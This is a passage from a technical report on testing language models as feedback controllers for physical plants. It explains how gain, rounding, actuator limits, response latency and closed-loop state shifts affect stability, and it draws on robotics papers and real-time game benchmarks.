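Errors in the readings behave differently from errors in the commands, because the gain k multiplies them before they reach the plant. If the readings contain independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the tank's deviation has a standard deviation of σ√(k/(2 − k)). That is 0.23σ for a gain of 0.1, 0.58σ for 0.5, σ for 1 and 3σ for 1.8. A low gain therefore filters noise in the readings but is slow to remove errors in the commands, so the best gain depends on where the errors arise.

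In a supervisory arrangement, the model's error is in the target it gives the inner controller. That controller responds to the difference between the target and the measurement, so its gain multiplies a target error just as it multiplies a reading error. The clearest evidence for this effect comes from robotics, although the models there are neural networks that imitate demonstrations, not language models. The network outputs target positions for the joints, and a conventional proportional-derivative controller moves the joints toward those positions. Robotics researchers call the proportional gain stiffness and the derivative gain damping.

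In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained such networks for many combinations of the two gains on six simulated tasks. Networks paired with soft, heavily damped controllers had larger offline errors than those paired with stiff controllers, but completed the tasks more often. To isolate the cause, they replayed identical movements with random noise about as large as the networks' offline errors. The soft, heavily damped controllers still succeeded at a high rate, while the stiff, lightly damped ones failed completely. A real robot arm, trained on 100 demonstrations for each of four settings, also did best with the soft, heavily damped controller.

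*Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) gives a formula for this effect in a single joint with independent target errors, where position variance is proportional to stiffness divided by damping. In a simulation of one joint with identical random errors throughout, doubling the stiffness and halving the damping raised the share of failed runs from 1% to 75%. Deviations faded more slowly in the setting with 1% failures, but much less of each error entered the loop. The size of p alone therefore does not determine how much a loop amplifies errors.

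Seo then trained networks to make a simulated robot arm pick up a can and put it down elsewhere. A run failed if the joints strayed too far from the expert's path.

| Inner controller | Offline loss | Peak joint error | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, heavily damped | 0.679 | 2.75 | 0% |
| Stiff, heavily damped | 0.382 | 3.12 | 1.3% |
| Soft, lightly damped | 0.714 | 3.98 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, lightly damped | 0.270 | 6.00 | 89.3% |

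The setting with the lowest offline loss failed most often. This is partly because of the scoring. A soft controller needs targets further from the joint's present position to produce the same movement, so the networks predicted different numbers in each setting and their losses are not on a common scale. The results average only three trained networks per setting, but they show that a tester can't compare offline losses between designs with different inner controllers.

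Seo also measured the amplification directly, by adding one small pulse to the running controller's command and recording the largest deviation that followed. The square of this deviation, multiplied by an offline loss measured near the states of the run, ranked all four settings correctly by failures. Seo presents the product only as a ranking. The underlying theory assumes independent errors, so it does not cover a constant error in the target. With such an error, a stable inner loop without other offsets settles exactly on the wrong target at any gain.

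These advantages of a low gain are easy to miss in a test that scores only the deviation. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), which compares methods for tuning the controller of a plant with several coupled variables, reports that optimising the tracking error alone favours high gains that drive the actuators close to their limits, and that no plant operator would use such a controller. Adding a penalty for control effort counteracts this bias towards high gains.

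### Why a well-regulated log hides a wrong gain

On recorded prompts, a controller that differs from the expert only in its gain k has a mean absolute error of |k − 0.5| times the mean |x|. This error shrinks as the expert regulates the tank better, and when x is zero, all gains give the same command. If the mean |x| were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the controller with a gain of 2.5 would have an error of only 0.02, a tenth of the biased controller's. In closed loop, starting from x = 0.01 instead of 0.1 would delay the high-gain controller's failure by only about six steps, or one minute.

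*Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) describes the records of continuous plants as rich in data but poor in information, because an input that hardly moves has no predictive power. The paper recommends removing long steady periods before fitting a model of a plant's dynamics. For an offline test, the useful parts of the log are start-ups, setpoint changes and recoveries from disturbances. A tester can find them automatically by computing a ratio of two variance estimates that stays near 1 while the plant is steady.

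With several variables, a log can contain large movements and still lack the data needed to identify a gain. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct two plants, each with two variables and a different expert. Both plants are stable, with or without their experts. When the first variable starts at zero, both experts keep it there, and the two logs are identical. The logs show the correct response to the second variable but not to the first.

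Any linear controller that matches these logs is unstable on at least one of the two plants. In the most extreme version, this instability makes a deviation in the first variable grow by at least 12.5% per step. More data of the same kind would not help, but Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation can work well if the expert's data vary enough in all directions. Their negative result also assumes that the designer does not know how the plant responds. A prompt that describes the plant gives a language model some of this knowledge, but a tester still has to check whether the model uses it.

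### Measuring the gain offline

A tester can also use the paired prompts that check a command's direction to measure the model's gain without a plant. For the tank, one prompt gives 59.5 °C and the other 60.5 °C. The tester sends each prompt several times and averages the commands. The gain is the difference between the two averages divided by the temperature difference, here one degree. The bias is the mean of the two averages, because the two readings are equally far from the setpoint. This test easily distinguishes the three controllers that had the same offline error.

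| Controller | Average command at 59.5 °C | Average command at 60.5 °C | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bias | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Random error | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gain of 2.5 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 2.5 | 0 |

The tester can measure the third quantity, the random spread s, by repeating the same prompt. If the loop is stable, the tester can then predict an offset of bias/k and a standard deviation of s/√(1 − p²) around it.

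The two readings should not be too close together. If the answers have a random spread of 0.2, ten answers at each of two readings 1 °C apart give a standard error of about 0.09 in the gain. With readings of 59.9 °C and 60.1 °C, the standard error would be about 0.45, too large to distinguish a safe gain of 1.5 from an unstable one of 2.3. A second probe with larger deviations shows whether the gain is the same further from the setpoint.

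Real commands also need converting into the units of the plant equation. Suppose the model lowers the heater setting from 0.60 to 0.35 between the two readings, and a full unit of heater setting changes the temperature by 2 °C per step. The gain is then 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The 2 °C figure has to come from an experiment or a trusted simulator, not from an ordinary log.

If the prompt contains earlier readings, changing only the latest one creates a sudden jump, and the model may respond to the jump as well as to the deviation. The tester should therefore vary the current deviation and the recent trend separately, using histories that the plant could produce.

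Other numbers in the prompt can also affect the answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) added irrelevant numbers to physics problems and measured the effect on the models' answer probabilities. Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive in 70 of 140 problem families, and Llama-3.1-8B in 32. Some of the largest effects came from numbers close to the correct answer, such as a distractor of 6.9 beside an answer of 6.928. These rates come from small models answering single questions, so they do not apply to a controller. But repeating the probe with different ambient temperatures or worked examples is an easy way to check whether the gain changes with them.

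Asking the model about its own stability is no substitute for the probe, even though current models can apply the theory well. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the correct stability verdict and range of stable gains every time for control loops on four plants. But a model can analyse a loop correctly and still choose a poor gain when it answers one reading at a time. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) found a similar gap when language models repeatedly chose how much stock to order before knowing the demand. The models overreacted to recent demand, and one failed to improve consistently even when its instructions included the formula for the correct order quantity.

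### Coarse commands and rounded readings

So far the commands could take any value, but many actuators and prompts allow only a few. The fan in Østensen and colleagues' box, for example, is either on or off. Suppose the tank's controller can choose only u = +1 or u = −1 and always picks the one that moves the water towards the setpoint. From x = 0.5 it chooses −1 and reaches −0.5, then chooses +1 and returns to 0.5, repeating forever in what engineers call a **limit cycle**. From x = 0.1 the cycle runs between 0.1 and −0.9. For any start within a degree of the setpoint, the average size of the deviation is 0.5.

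On the log with a mean |x| of 0.1, this controller has a mean absolute error of 0.95, almost five times that of the controller with a gain of 2.5. Yet it keeps the tank within a degree of the setpoint indefinitely, while the other controller drives the temperature away from the setpoint. Whether a permanent swing of this size is acceptable depends on the process. Shorter time steps reduce the swing because each command then changes the temperature less.

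Rounded readings also limit precision. The prompt shows the deviation x as a rounded value, q(x). *Quantized control via locational optimization* treats the rounding as an added error, q(x) − x, which the gain multiplies before it enters the loop. With readings in whole degrees, this error is at most half a degree. If a tank under the expert's rule starts at x = 0.9, the prompt shows 1, so the controller sends the command −0.5 and the deviation falls to 0.4. The prompt then shows 0, so the controller does nothing and the deviation stays at 0.4.

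At higher gains, rounding can keep an otherwise stable loop oscillating indefinitely. With exact readings, a gain of 1.5 halves the size of the deviation at every step. With readings rounded to whole degrees, a deviation of 0.6 reads as 1, so the controller applies −1.5 and the deviation becomes −0.9. That reads as −1, so the controller applies +1.5 and the deviation returns to 0.6. The offline score cannot detect this cycle because each command is correct for the reading in the prompt.

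*Switched control for quantized feedback systems* (Papadopoulos, Terraneo and colleagues, 2017) studies the tank's plant equation with a constant disturbance and with both readings and commands rounded to whole units. A controller with proportional and integral terms removes the deviation completely when nothing is rounded, but with rounding, a disturbance of 1.2 units per step made the rounded reading swing endlessly between −1 and 1. No whole-number command can cancel 1.2, so the remainder builds up undetected until the rounded reading changes. Papadopoulos and colleagues halved the swing with a controller that drops the fractional part of its stored command whenever the rounded reading is zero.

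The limitation is more serious for a plant that drifts away from its setpoint by itself, such as a pendulum balanced upright. *Networked control systems* (2014) summarises Delchamps's 1990 proof that, with readings of fixed resolution, no rule based only on the latest reading can bring such a plant to rest exactly at its setpoint. The plant keeps moving irregularly near the setpoint instead. An offline test should therefore use the same number of decimals in readings and commands as the prompts in operation.

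### Where the linear picture stops

The plant equation allows commands of any size, but a real heater cannot go below zero or above full power. If the tank's command has to stay between −1 and 1, the temperature swings under the controller with a gain of 2.5 grow only until the commands reach those limits. The deviation then alternates between about 0.51 and −0.49, and the unstable controller behaves like the one with only two commands. In a test, its instability would appear as a steady oscillation, which a tester who looks only for runaway temperatures could miss.

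Command limits are more dangerous when the plant drifts away by itself. For a plant with x(next) = 1.2x + u and the same limits, a deviation of more than 5 grows by more than 1 per step without control, which is more than any permitted command can offset. The controller cannot bring the plant back from such a deviation, however well it responds to small ones.

With several coupled variables, a single gain no longer decides stability. Imagine two connected tanks in which each controller halves its own tank's deviation at every step, but 0.6 of the other tank's deviation also carries over:

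x₁(next) = 0.5x₁ + 0.6x₂
x₂(next) = 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂

Each loop looks stable by itself, but if both tanks start one degree too warm, they are 1.1 degrees too warm after one step and 1.21 after two. A matrix of four numbers now replaces the factor p, and the combined system is stable only if all the matrix's eigenvalues have a size below 1. Eigenvalues are the factors by which certain combinations of the variables grow or shrink at each step, and here they are 1.1 and −0.1. A gain probe for such a plant has to change each reading in turn and record all the commands each time.

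The matrix also has to describe the real plant. Abuduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, tested controllers designed on a learned model of a robot. The usual stability check runs the learned model on its own predictions. In tests on four simulated plants, all 40 standard controllers passed this check but were unstable on the plants themselves. In one case the learned model predicted that a double pendulum on a cart would recover from a tilt of 0.6 degrees, but the pendulum fell. Even a model with small prediction errors can fail in this way, because stability near the target depends on how small changes in the current state affect the next one. When Abuduweili and Liu forced the learned model to match the plant's measured response near the target, all 40 controllers were stable.

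Unlike a conventional controller's output, a language model's answer may not change smoothly with the reading. A rise from 59.9 °C to 60.0 °C is small, but it changes every digit of the reading in the prompt. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes how rewording, a different template or even a spelling mistake can change a model's answer when the meaning stays the same. Where the answer jumps in this way, the gain is only an average slope, and the jumps around it act as errors.

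A finer probe can estimate the size of the model's errors. The tester varies the reading from 59.0 to 61.0 °C in steps of 0.1, fits a straight line to the commands and takes the largest departure from the line as E. If the slope gives a gain of 0.5 and the largest departure, including the bias, is 0.3, the bound on the remaining deviation is 0.6 °C. This estimate applies only to the range of readings and the wording used in the probe.

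## Delay: commands that arrive after the plant has moved

The gain limits derived so far assume that each command acts on the deviation it was computed from. But a language model takes seconds or longer to write its answer, and the water temperature keeps changing in the meantime. By the time the heater setting changes, the deviation may have shrunk, grown or changed sign. An offline score cannot reflect the effect of this delay, because a recorded reading stays the same however long the model takes.

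### Response latency, action age and hold

Suppose the software reads the thermometer at 0 seconds, the model answers at 13 seconds, and the heater accepts new settings only every 10 seconds. The setting then changes at 20 seconds and stays until another replaces it at 30 seconds. The **response latency**, from reading to answer, is 13 seconds. The **action age**, from reading to applied command, is 20 seconds. The heater holds the setting for 10 seconds, so by the end of the hold it is acting on a 30-second-old reading.

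*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines response latency and action age in the same way for computer games that keep running while a model decides. In its version of Snake, the snake moves one square every 667 milliseconds. In one game, a model took 824 milliseconds to choose a left turn that was safe when the model saw the board. The snake had moved by then, and the turn ended the game.

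Published latencies don't always measure the same thing. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) count only the time during which an agent cannot act. One of their agents has a response latency of 0.00 seconds, although a language model takes time to check its actions in the background. Du and Chan use a single latency for supervisory arrangements and assume that calls start at least one latency apart, so in their equations the hold is never shorter than the latency. A tester comparing two papers therefore needs to know when the reading was taken, when the command took effect and how long it stayed in effect.

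### The largest stable gain for a given delay

Let d be the action age in ten-second steps. The controller now responds to the deviation of d steps ago, and the tank follows

x(next) = x − k·x(d steps ago).

Delay makes the controller keep correcting a deviation after it has already sent enough correction. With an action age of 20 seconds, the readings at 10 and 20 seconds still show the full starting deviation, so the controller sends the same correction three times before the readings show any effect.

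To find the limit, try a solution in which every step multiplies the deviation by the same factor z. Substituting it into the equation gives

z^(d+1) − z^d + k = 0, or k = z^d(1 − z).

The factor z can be a complex number, which represents an oscillation. Its size |z| determines whether the oscillation shrinks or grows, and its angle θ determines how far the oscillation advances per step. At the limit of stability |z| = 1, and the size of 1 − z is then 2 sin(θ/2). This gives k = 2 sin(θ/2). The gain k is a positive real number, so the angles on the right-hand side must cancel: dθ + θ/2 − π/2 = 0. The smallest gain at which this happens has θ = π/(2d + 1), and the loop is stable for

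0 < k < 2 sin(π/(2(2d + 1))).

The result comes from population biology, where Levin and May (1976) studied equations of this kind in *A note on difference-delay equations*. Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0* states it in the equivalent form 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1)). *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) derives it again for neural networks trained on outdated information. The equation in *PipeMare* includes a bounded error at every step, like the error e in the tank's equation, and has the same limit on the gain.

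The table applies the limit to the tank. The last column shows how the slowest-fading part of a deviation develops under the expert's rule.

| d | Action age | Largest stable gain | Deviation at a gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 2 | Halves every 10 s |
| 1 | 10 s | 1 | Halves every 20 s |
| 2 | 20 s | 0.618 | Halves about every 110 s |
| 3 | 30 s | 0.445 | Doubles about every 290 s |

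The expert's gain of 0.5 is therefore stable with 20 seconds of delay and unstable with 30, although the expert gives the same answer to any given temperature in both cases. Suppose the tank starts one degree too warm and the heater stays at its steady setting until the first answer arrives. The next three peaks in the temperature error are −0.75, 0.56 and −0.41 degrees with a 20-second delay, and −1.25, 1.5 and −1.78 degrees with a 30-second delay.

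Even at 20 seconds, a model whose real gain is 0.62 instead of 0.5 would be unstable, though an offline test would show only a small error. Any delay in the plant also adds to d. If the heating element needs ten seconds to warm up, a model with an action age of 20 seconds behaves like one with 30.

The period of the oscillation helps to identify its cause. At the limit, one full cycle takes 4d + 2 steps, or 100 seconds for an action age of 20 seconds. With no delay, too high a gain makes the temperature cross the setpoint at every reading.

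### Two ways to run a 20-second model

A model that needs 20 seconds per answer can still supply a new command every ten seconds if the software sends each request before the previous answer has arrived. Two requests are then always in progress. Each command has an action age of 20 seconds and a hold of 10 seconds, so the tank follows the equation for d = 2:

x(next) = x − 0.5·x(2 steps ago).

The gain of 0.5 is below the limit of 0.618, and the loop is stable.

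The simpler program sends one request at a time. It takes a reading, waits 20 seconds, applies the answer, and immediately takes the next reading. The action age is again 20 seconds, but each command now stays on the heater for 20 seconds as well. Let y be the deviation at the moments when the software takes a reading. A command of −0.5y per ten seconds, held for twice as long, changes the temperature by −y. The equation over 20-second steps is therefore

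y(next) = y − 2 × 0.5·y(1 step ago) = y − y(1 step ago).

This is the delay equation with d = 1 and a gain of 1, which is exactly at the stability limit. *Local stability implies global stability for the 2-dimensional Ricker map* (Bartha, Garab and Krisztin, 2012) gives the roots for one step of delay as z = (1 ± i√(4k − 1))/2 when the gain k is above 1/4. These roots have magnitude √k, so at a gain of 1 the oscillation neither shrinks nor grows.

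| Time (s) | Overlapping requests | One request at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 80 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 120 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 140 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 160 | −0.31 | 0 |

Both programs use the same model, give it 20 seconds per answer and get the correct answer to every reading. They differ only in how long they hold each command. Overlapping the requests doubles the number of calls, but a developer can also stabilise the simpler program by halving the gain to 0.25, because a command that was right for a ten-second hold is too strong for a longer one. With the lower gain, each 20-second command removes half of the deviation it responds to, and the swings halve every 40 seconds.

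### Paused and running games

The tank example shows how delay can affect a controller that gives perfect answers. Two recent benchmarks measure its effect on current models by giving them the same tasks with and without time pressure. Both use software environments, mostly small games, rather than physical plants, but they are useful here because their clocks can be stopped. The environment waits while the model computes under a **paused clock** and keeps moving under a **live clock**.

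Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench from 180 tasks in six types of game. The models receive the game state as text and choose from a list of permitted actions. Until an answer arrives, the last accepted control stays active, as in a control loop with a hold. The score is progress in the game, from 0 to 100, averaged over ten test tasks per type.

The main comparison is between GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that takes about 19 seconds per answer, and Jev, which answers in about half a second. Jev is a decision model, which scores a given list of choices instead of writing out its reasoning.

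| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Temple (dodging obstacles) | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Bird (timing wing flaps) | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |

GPT-6.1-sol won five of the six games with a paused clock but lost all six with a live clock, averaging 1.51 to Jev's 13.51. Its answers came too late. In Snake, half of them took more than 14 seconds, and the snake makes 21 moves in that time.

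Although Jev is fast, it also lost half of its average score when the clock ran. Low latency did not guarantee a good score. JevK5 4B, the fastest model in the test, answered in a quarter of a second but averaged only 7.4, while StartLux 27B took 0.8 seconds and had the best average, 16.6. Ten tasks per game are too few to rank models with similar scores, but the reversal between GPT-6.1-sol and Jev is far too large to be due to chance.

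Zheng and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulated fires, floods and storms, where an agent has to rescue valuable objects. Their software converts the model's computing time into frames at the simulator's frame rate, then advances the disaster by that many frames while the agent stands still. This adjustment moved GPT-3.5 from sixth to first among seven language models, because it needed only 2.5 seconds per decision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took 13 seconds per decision and averaged four actions per attempt, fell from first to sixth. These models are old, but the finding that pausing the simulator can reverse a ranking does not depend on their age.

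### A slow model that teaches a fast one

A slow model's better decisions are still useful if it makes them before the game starts. Pan and colleagues tested this with their method TORSI, which uses GPT-6.1-sol as the teacher and Jev as the student. The student first plays ten practice tasks in real time. The teacher studies the failures, then returns to saved moments in those games and tries other actions with the clock paused or slowed. It uses both the successful and the failed attempts to write short instructions, such as releasing the jump button before starting another jump. The student tests the drafts at its normal speed, and the teacher revises them.

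New instructions replace the old ones only if they improve the average score on ten separate validation tasks. The final score comes from another ten tasks that are not used in teaching. The student never calls the teacher during play, so the teacher's 19-second latency doesn't delay the student's decisions.

Two rounds of teaching raised Jev's average live score from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games, for about $24 in total. That is close to the 28.3 the untaught Jev scored with the clock paused, but well below GPT-6.1-sol's paused average of 43.9. The gains depended on practice. After one round of teaching, the score was 19.4 when both teacher and student practised, but 13.1 when the teacher only read about the failures. The versions with less practice also had a smaller budget, which may explain part of this difference.

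The same instructions, unchanged, raised the average scores of three other models. StartLux 4B's average doubled from 12.2 to 25.1, mostly because its Temple score rose from 2 to 65. StartLux 27B improved overall but got worse in Tetris and Temple.

For a physical plant, the method depends on a good simulator, because the teacher has to return to a saved moment and try something else, and nobody can return a real reactor to an earlier state. All the tests also used the same six games as the teaching.

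### The same model in a slower environment

A fast model and a slow one may also differ in ability, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of speed. In *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) instead keep the model the same and change the speed of the environment. They built 100 small visual games, such as one where a keyboard's keys move while the player types a code. The models see screenshots and act with mouse and keyboard. At a slowdown of 16, one second of game time takes 16 seconds of real time, while the model computes at its usual speed.

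The table shows the share of the 100 games that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved at the highest difficulty, using its low and highest reasoning settings.

| Speed of the game | Low reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 4 times slower | – | 17% |
| 16 times slower | – | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 58% | 75% |

More time raised the pass rate at every stage, on games that were otherwise identical. Slow responses therefore caused most of Astra's failures at normal speed. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, solved 9 of 20 at normal speed, so a player who reacts quickly can solve many of them.

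The gap between a 64-fold slowdown and a full pause is harder to explain. At that slowdown, only 0.16 seconds of game time pass during a ten-second answer, yet Astra still solved 18 fewer games than with a paused clock. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks stay hard as long as anything is moving. Testers therefore can't assume that a very slow simulation will give the same results as a paused one.

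GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, was tested only at normal speed and with the game paused. Pausing raised its pass rate from 6.0% to 29.8%, averaged over five difficulty levels. Luna still failed 70% of the games with unlimited time, so slowness is only one of its weaknesses.

Astra partly made up for its slowness when it was allowed to write code. It wrote scripts that found the moving keys by comparing images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, and its pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. In effect, Astra had set up supervisory control, with its scripts as the fast controller.

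### Why more reasoning can make control worse

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and every step takes time. An offline test rewards the better answer and ignores the time. The tank shows how the two effects can conflict. Imagine a model with two settings and overlapping requests every ten seconds:

- With little reasoning, it answers in 10 seconds with a gain of 0.6, so each of its answers is 20% too strong.
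- With long reasoning, it answers in 30 seconds with a gain of exactly 0.5, and its offline error is zero.

With a 10-second delay, the gain limit is 1, so a gain of 0.6 is stable and deviations halve about every 27 seconds. With a 30-second delay, the limit falls to 0.445, so the same gain produces growing oscillations even though the model's answers are perfect. A developer who chooses between the two settings by offline score will therefore choose the 30-second one, which is unstable.

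Astra's results show the same conflict in a milder form. On versions of the games that did not require quick reactions, the highest reasoning setting solved 66% and the low setting 58%. On the originals at normal speed, the difference was one game in a hundred. The extra reasoning did not reduce the pass rate here, but it added almost nothing and raised the cost per attempt from $2.76 to $4.50. The highest setting led by 15 points when the games were slowed by a factor of 64, and by 17 points when they were paused.

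*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a conflict between capability and speed, since a model's size and type determine both, and treats the model's latency as a lower bound on the latency of the whole control system. How much this latency matters depends on the plant. A 30-second answer is too slow for the example tank, but it would hardly matter in a large storage tank whose controller takes an hour to correct half of a deviation. A tester therefore has to find the right amount of reasoning for each plant by running the closed loop with a live clock at several reasoning settings.

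### Extra delay in a robot controller

The evidence closest to a physical plant comes from robotics. In *DynamicVLA*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 0.4 billion parameters to pick up moving objects and place them on a target. The model receives camera images and an instruction, and each answer contains 20 arm commands, one for every 40 milliseconds. An answer takes 0.226 seconds to compute, about as long as six commands last.

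The controller deals with this latency in two ways. It starts a new request as soon as the last one finishes, while the arm keeps carrying out earlier commands. When an answer arrives, the controller throws away the first six commands because the times they were planned for have passed. The researchers switched these two measures on and off in simulation, with 1,800 trials per version.

| Version | Successful trials |
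|---|---|
| Waits for each answer, uses all commands | 30.3% |
| Waits for each answer, discards expired commands | 36.1% |
| Overlaps computing and moving, uses all commands | 39.7% |
| Overlaps computing and moving, discards expired commands | 47.1% |

The model was identical in all four versions, so the handling of time alone accounts for a difference of almost 17 points.

Xie and colleagues then added an artificial delay to every answer. With n commands per answer and a latency of m commands, n − m usable commands remain, and they have to last until the next answer arrives m commands later. The arm therefore never has to wait if n ≥ 2m. With J commands of extra delay the condition becomes

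n ≥ 2(m + J).

For n = 20 and m = 6, the condition holds up to J = 4, which is an extra 0.16 seconds. Chen (2026), in *Same Path, Less Time*, derives a similar condition for robots that request a new plan at fixed intervals. The plan has to cover two latencies plus the interval between requests.

| Extra delay | Successful trials | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 8.53 s |
| 0.08 s | 47.1% | 8.53 s |
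| 0.16 s | 47.1% | 8.53 s |
| 0.24 s | 44.4% | 8.79 s |
| 0.32 s | 41.9% | 8.97 s |

Performance fell only when the condition no longer held and the arm had to wait. The decline was gradual, unlike the tank's sharp stability limit, because each trial is a short task in which a late movement may still succeed. But the table's first three rows are suspiciously similar. With a longer delay the arm acts on older images, so we would expect at least a few of the 1,800 trials to turn out differently. The table is therefore stronger evidence that waiting lowers performance than that old images are harmless.

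Xie and colleagues also varied the size of the language model inside the controller. The success rate rose from 44.2% with 8 layers to 47.1% with 16 and 48.4% with 24, then fell to 42.1% with 32. The largest version took 0.373 seconds per answer, but something besides latency, perhaps its training, must have contributed to the drop, because the 16-layer version performed no worse with an artificial delay of about the same total length.

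### Setting a latency budget

A latency budget is the largest action age that the loop can tolerate, divided among everything that takes up time. The tester starts with the gain from the paired prompts and expresses it per second. The expert's gain of 0.5 per ten-second step is 0.05 per second. For a plant like the tank, the delay limit then reduces to a simple rule whenever the action age is a whole number of holds, and at least one:

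gain per second × (action age + half the hold) < about 1.5.

The exact limit lies between 1.5 and 1.57. The bracketed term is the average age of the reading on which the actuator's current command is based. For the 20-second model, the product is 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 with overlapping requests and 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 with one request at a time.

A loop just inside the limit swings for minutes after every disturbance, so the budget needs a margin. If the tester allows only half the limit, 0.75, the average age can be at most 15 seconds. With a 10-second hold, that leaves 10 seconds for the action age. Deviations then halve every 20 seconds, and the loop stays stable as long as the model's real gain is less than twice the measured gain.

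Besides the model's computing time, the ten seconds have to cover sensor filtering, the network, queues at the model provider, the parser, the safety checks and the wait until the actuator next accepts a command. A design that lets the model revise a rejected answer twice, as Rosenthal's distillation supervisor does, must also leave time for three answers in a row.

The average latency is the wrong figure to compare with the budget. Pan and colleagues report the median and the 95th percentile, the time that one answer in twenty exceeds:

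| Model and game | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, Mario | 1.0 s | 2.6 s |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, Mario | 0.9 s | 13.6 s |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Snake | 3.3 s | 36.8 s |
| GPT-6.1-sol, Bird | 5.5 s | 13.5 s |
| GPT-6.1-sol, Tetris | 31.1 s | 86.1 s |

MiMo's median latency in Mario is slightly lower than Jev's, but its slowest answers take five times as long as Jev's and would exceed the tank's ten-second budget. GPT-6.1-sol averages 19 seconds, just under the tank's outer limit of 20 seconds, but its 95th percentile was above 34 seconds in three of the six games. Its latency also varied greatly with the task, so the tester has to measure it with the prompts the controller will use.

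Even the 95th percentile of response time is too low a limit for a loop that runs all day. With a request every ten seconds, 18 of the 360 answers each hour would be late. At the 99th percentile, about four would still be late. Estimating the 99th percentile takes at least several hundred measurements, because with only a hundred, the estimate depends on the slowest one or two.

Language models also tend to answer more slowly when delay matters more. Vyas and Mercangöz measured longer and more variable latencies on their physical heater than in simulation, partly because the model needed more attempts when the temperature was not at the expected value. Testers should therefore record latencies during disturbances and start-ups as well as in steady operation.

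Since no percentile covers every answer, the software needs a deadline, set by the delay budget, after which it discards the answer and uses the fallback. Holding the last value, as Du and Chan assume after a failed call, is usually acceptable for a setpoint but can be harmful for a direct heater command. In the ideal tank without delay, a command meant to remove half of a deviation in 10 seconds will, if held, remove all of it in 20 and then overshoot. For direct heater commands, returning to the steady heater setting is safer.

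The delay limit assumes a constant delay, but in practice the delay varies from one answer to the next. When requests overlap, answers can even return in the wrong order, and the software has to drop an answer if it has already applied one based on a newer reading. The simplest remedy is to hold early answers and apply every answer at the same action age, equal to the deadline. This loses the benefit of quick answers, but the tester can then simulate the loop with the same fixed delay it will have on the plant.

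## States that the model produces by its own actions

A controller that acts late or too strongly keeps the tank further from its setpoint than the expert did. The model then receives prompts that rarely occur in the expert's log. If it answers these less accurately, its average error is higher in operation than on the log, even though its accuracy on each prompt is unchanged.

### One model, two mixes of states

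Suppose a model gives a wrong command on 1% of prompts near the setpoint and on 40% of prompts far from it. A command counts as wrong if it differs from the expert's by more than a chosen tolerance. If far states make up a share f of all prompts, the average error is

0.01 × (1 − f) + 0.40 × f.

| Source of the prompts | Share of far states | Errors near the setpoint | Errors far from it | Average error |
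|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's log | 5% | 0.95% | 2.0% | 2.95% |
| Closed loop | 40% | 0.6% | 16.0% | 16.6% |

On the log, the model is right 97% of the time. In the loop it is wrong on one prompt in six.

The model itself can cause this rise in far states. Suppose draughts push a tank's temperature far from its setpoint once in 95 steps on average, and bringing it back takes five correct commands in a row. The expert always recovers in five steps, so under its control the tank is far from its setpoint 5% of the time. The model's errors near the setpoint also push the temperature away, so excursions start about twice as often. Each wrong command during an excursion restarts the recovery, which lengthens the average excursion from 5 steps to about 30. Together, these effects keep the tank far from its setpoint about 38% of the time.

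The same arithmetic shows which improvements matter.

| Change to the model | Error on the log | Error in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95% | 15.7% |
| No errors near the setpoint | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| Far error cut from 40% to 10% | 1.45% | 2.1% |

The two improvements look similar on the log. In closed-loop operation, better answers far from the setpoint help much more, because the plant recovers faster and so spends fewer steps there.

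### How errors compound over a run

The standard analysis of this problem comes from imitation learning, which trains a controller to copy recorded expert commands. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total penalty for errors can grow with the square of the length of the run. Their bound doesn't depend on how the controller was made, so it also applies to a language model that has only been given a prompt.

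Let ε be the fraction of wrong commands the controller gives in states the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps in a run. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the controller's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to εT², because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and each mistake can spoil up to T steps.

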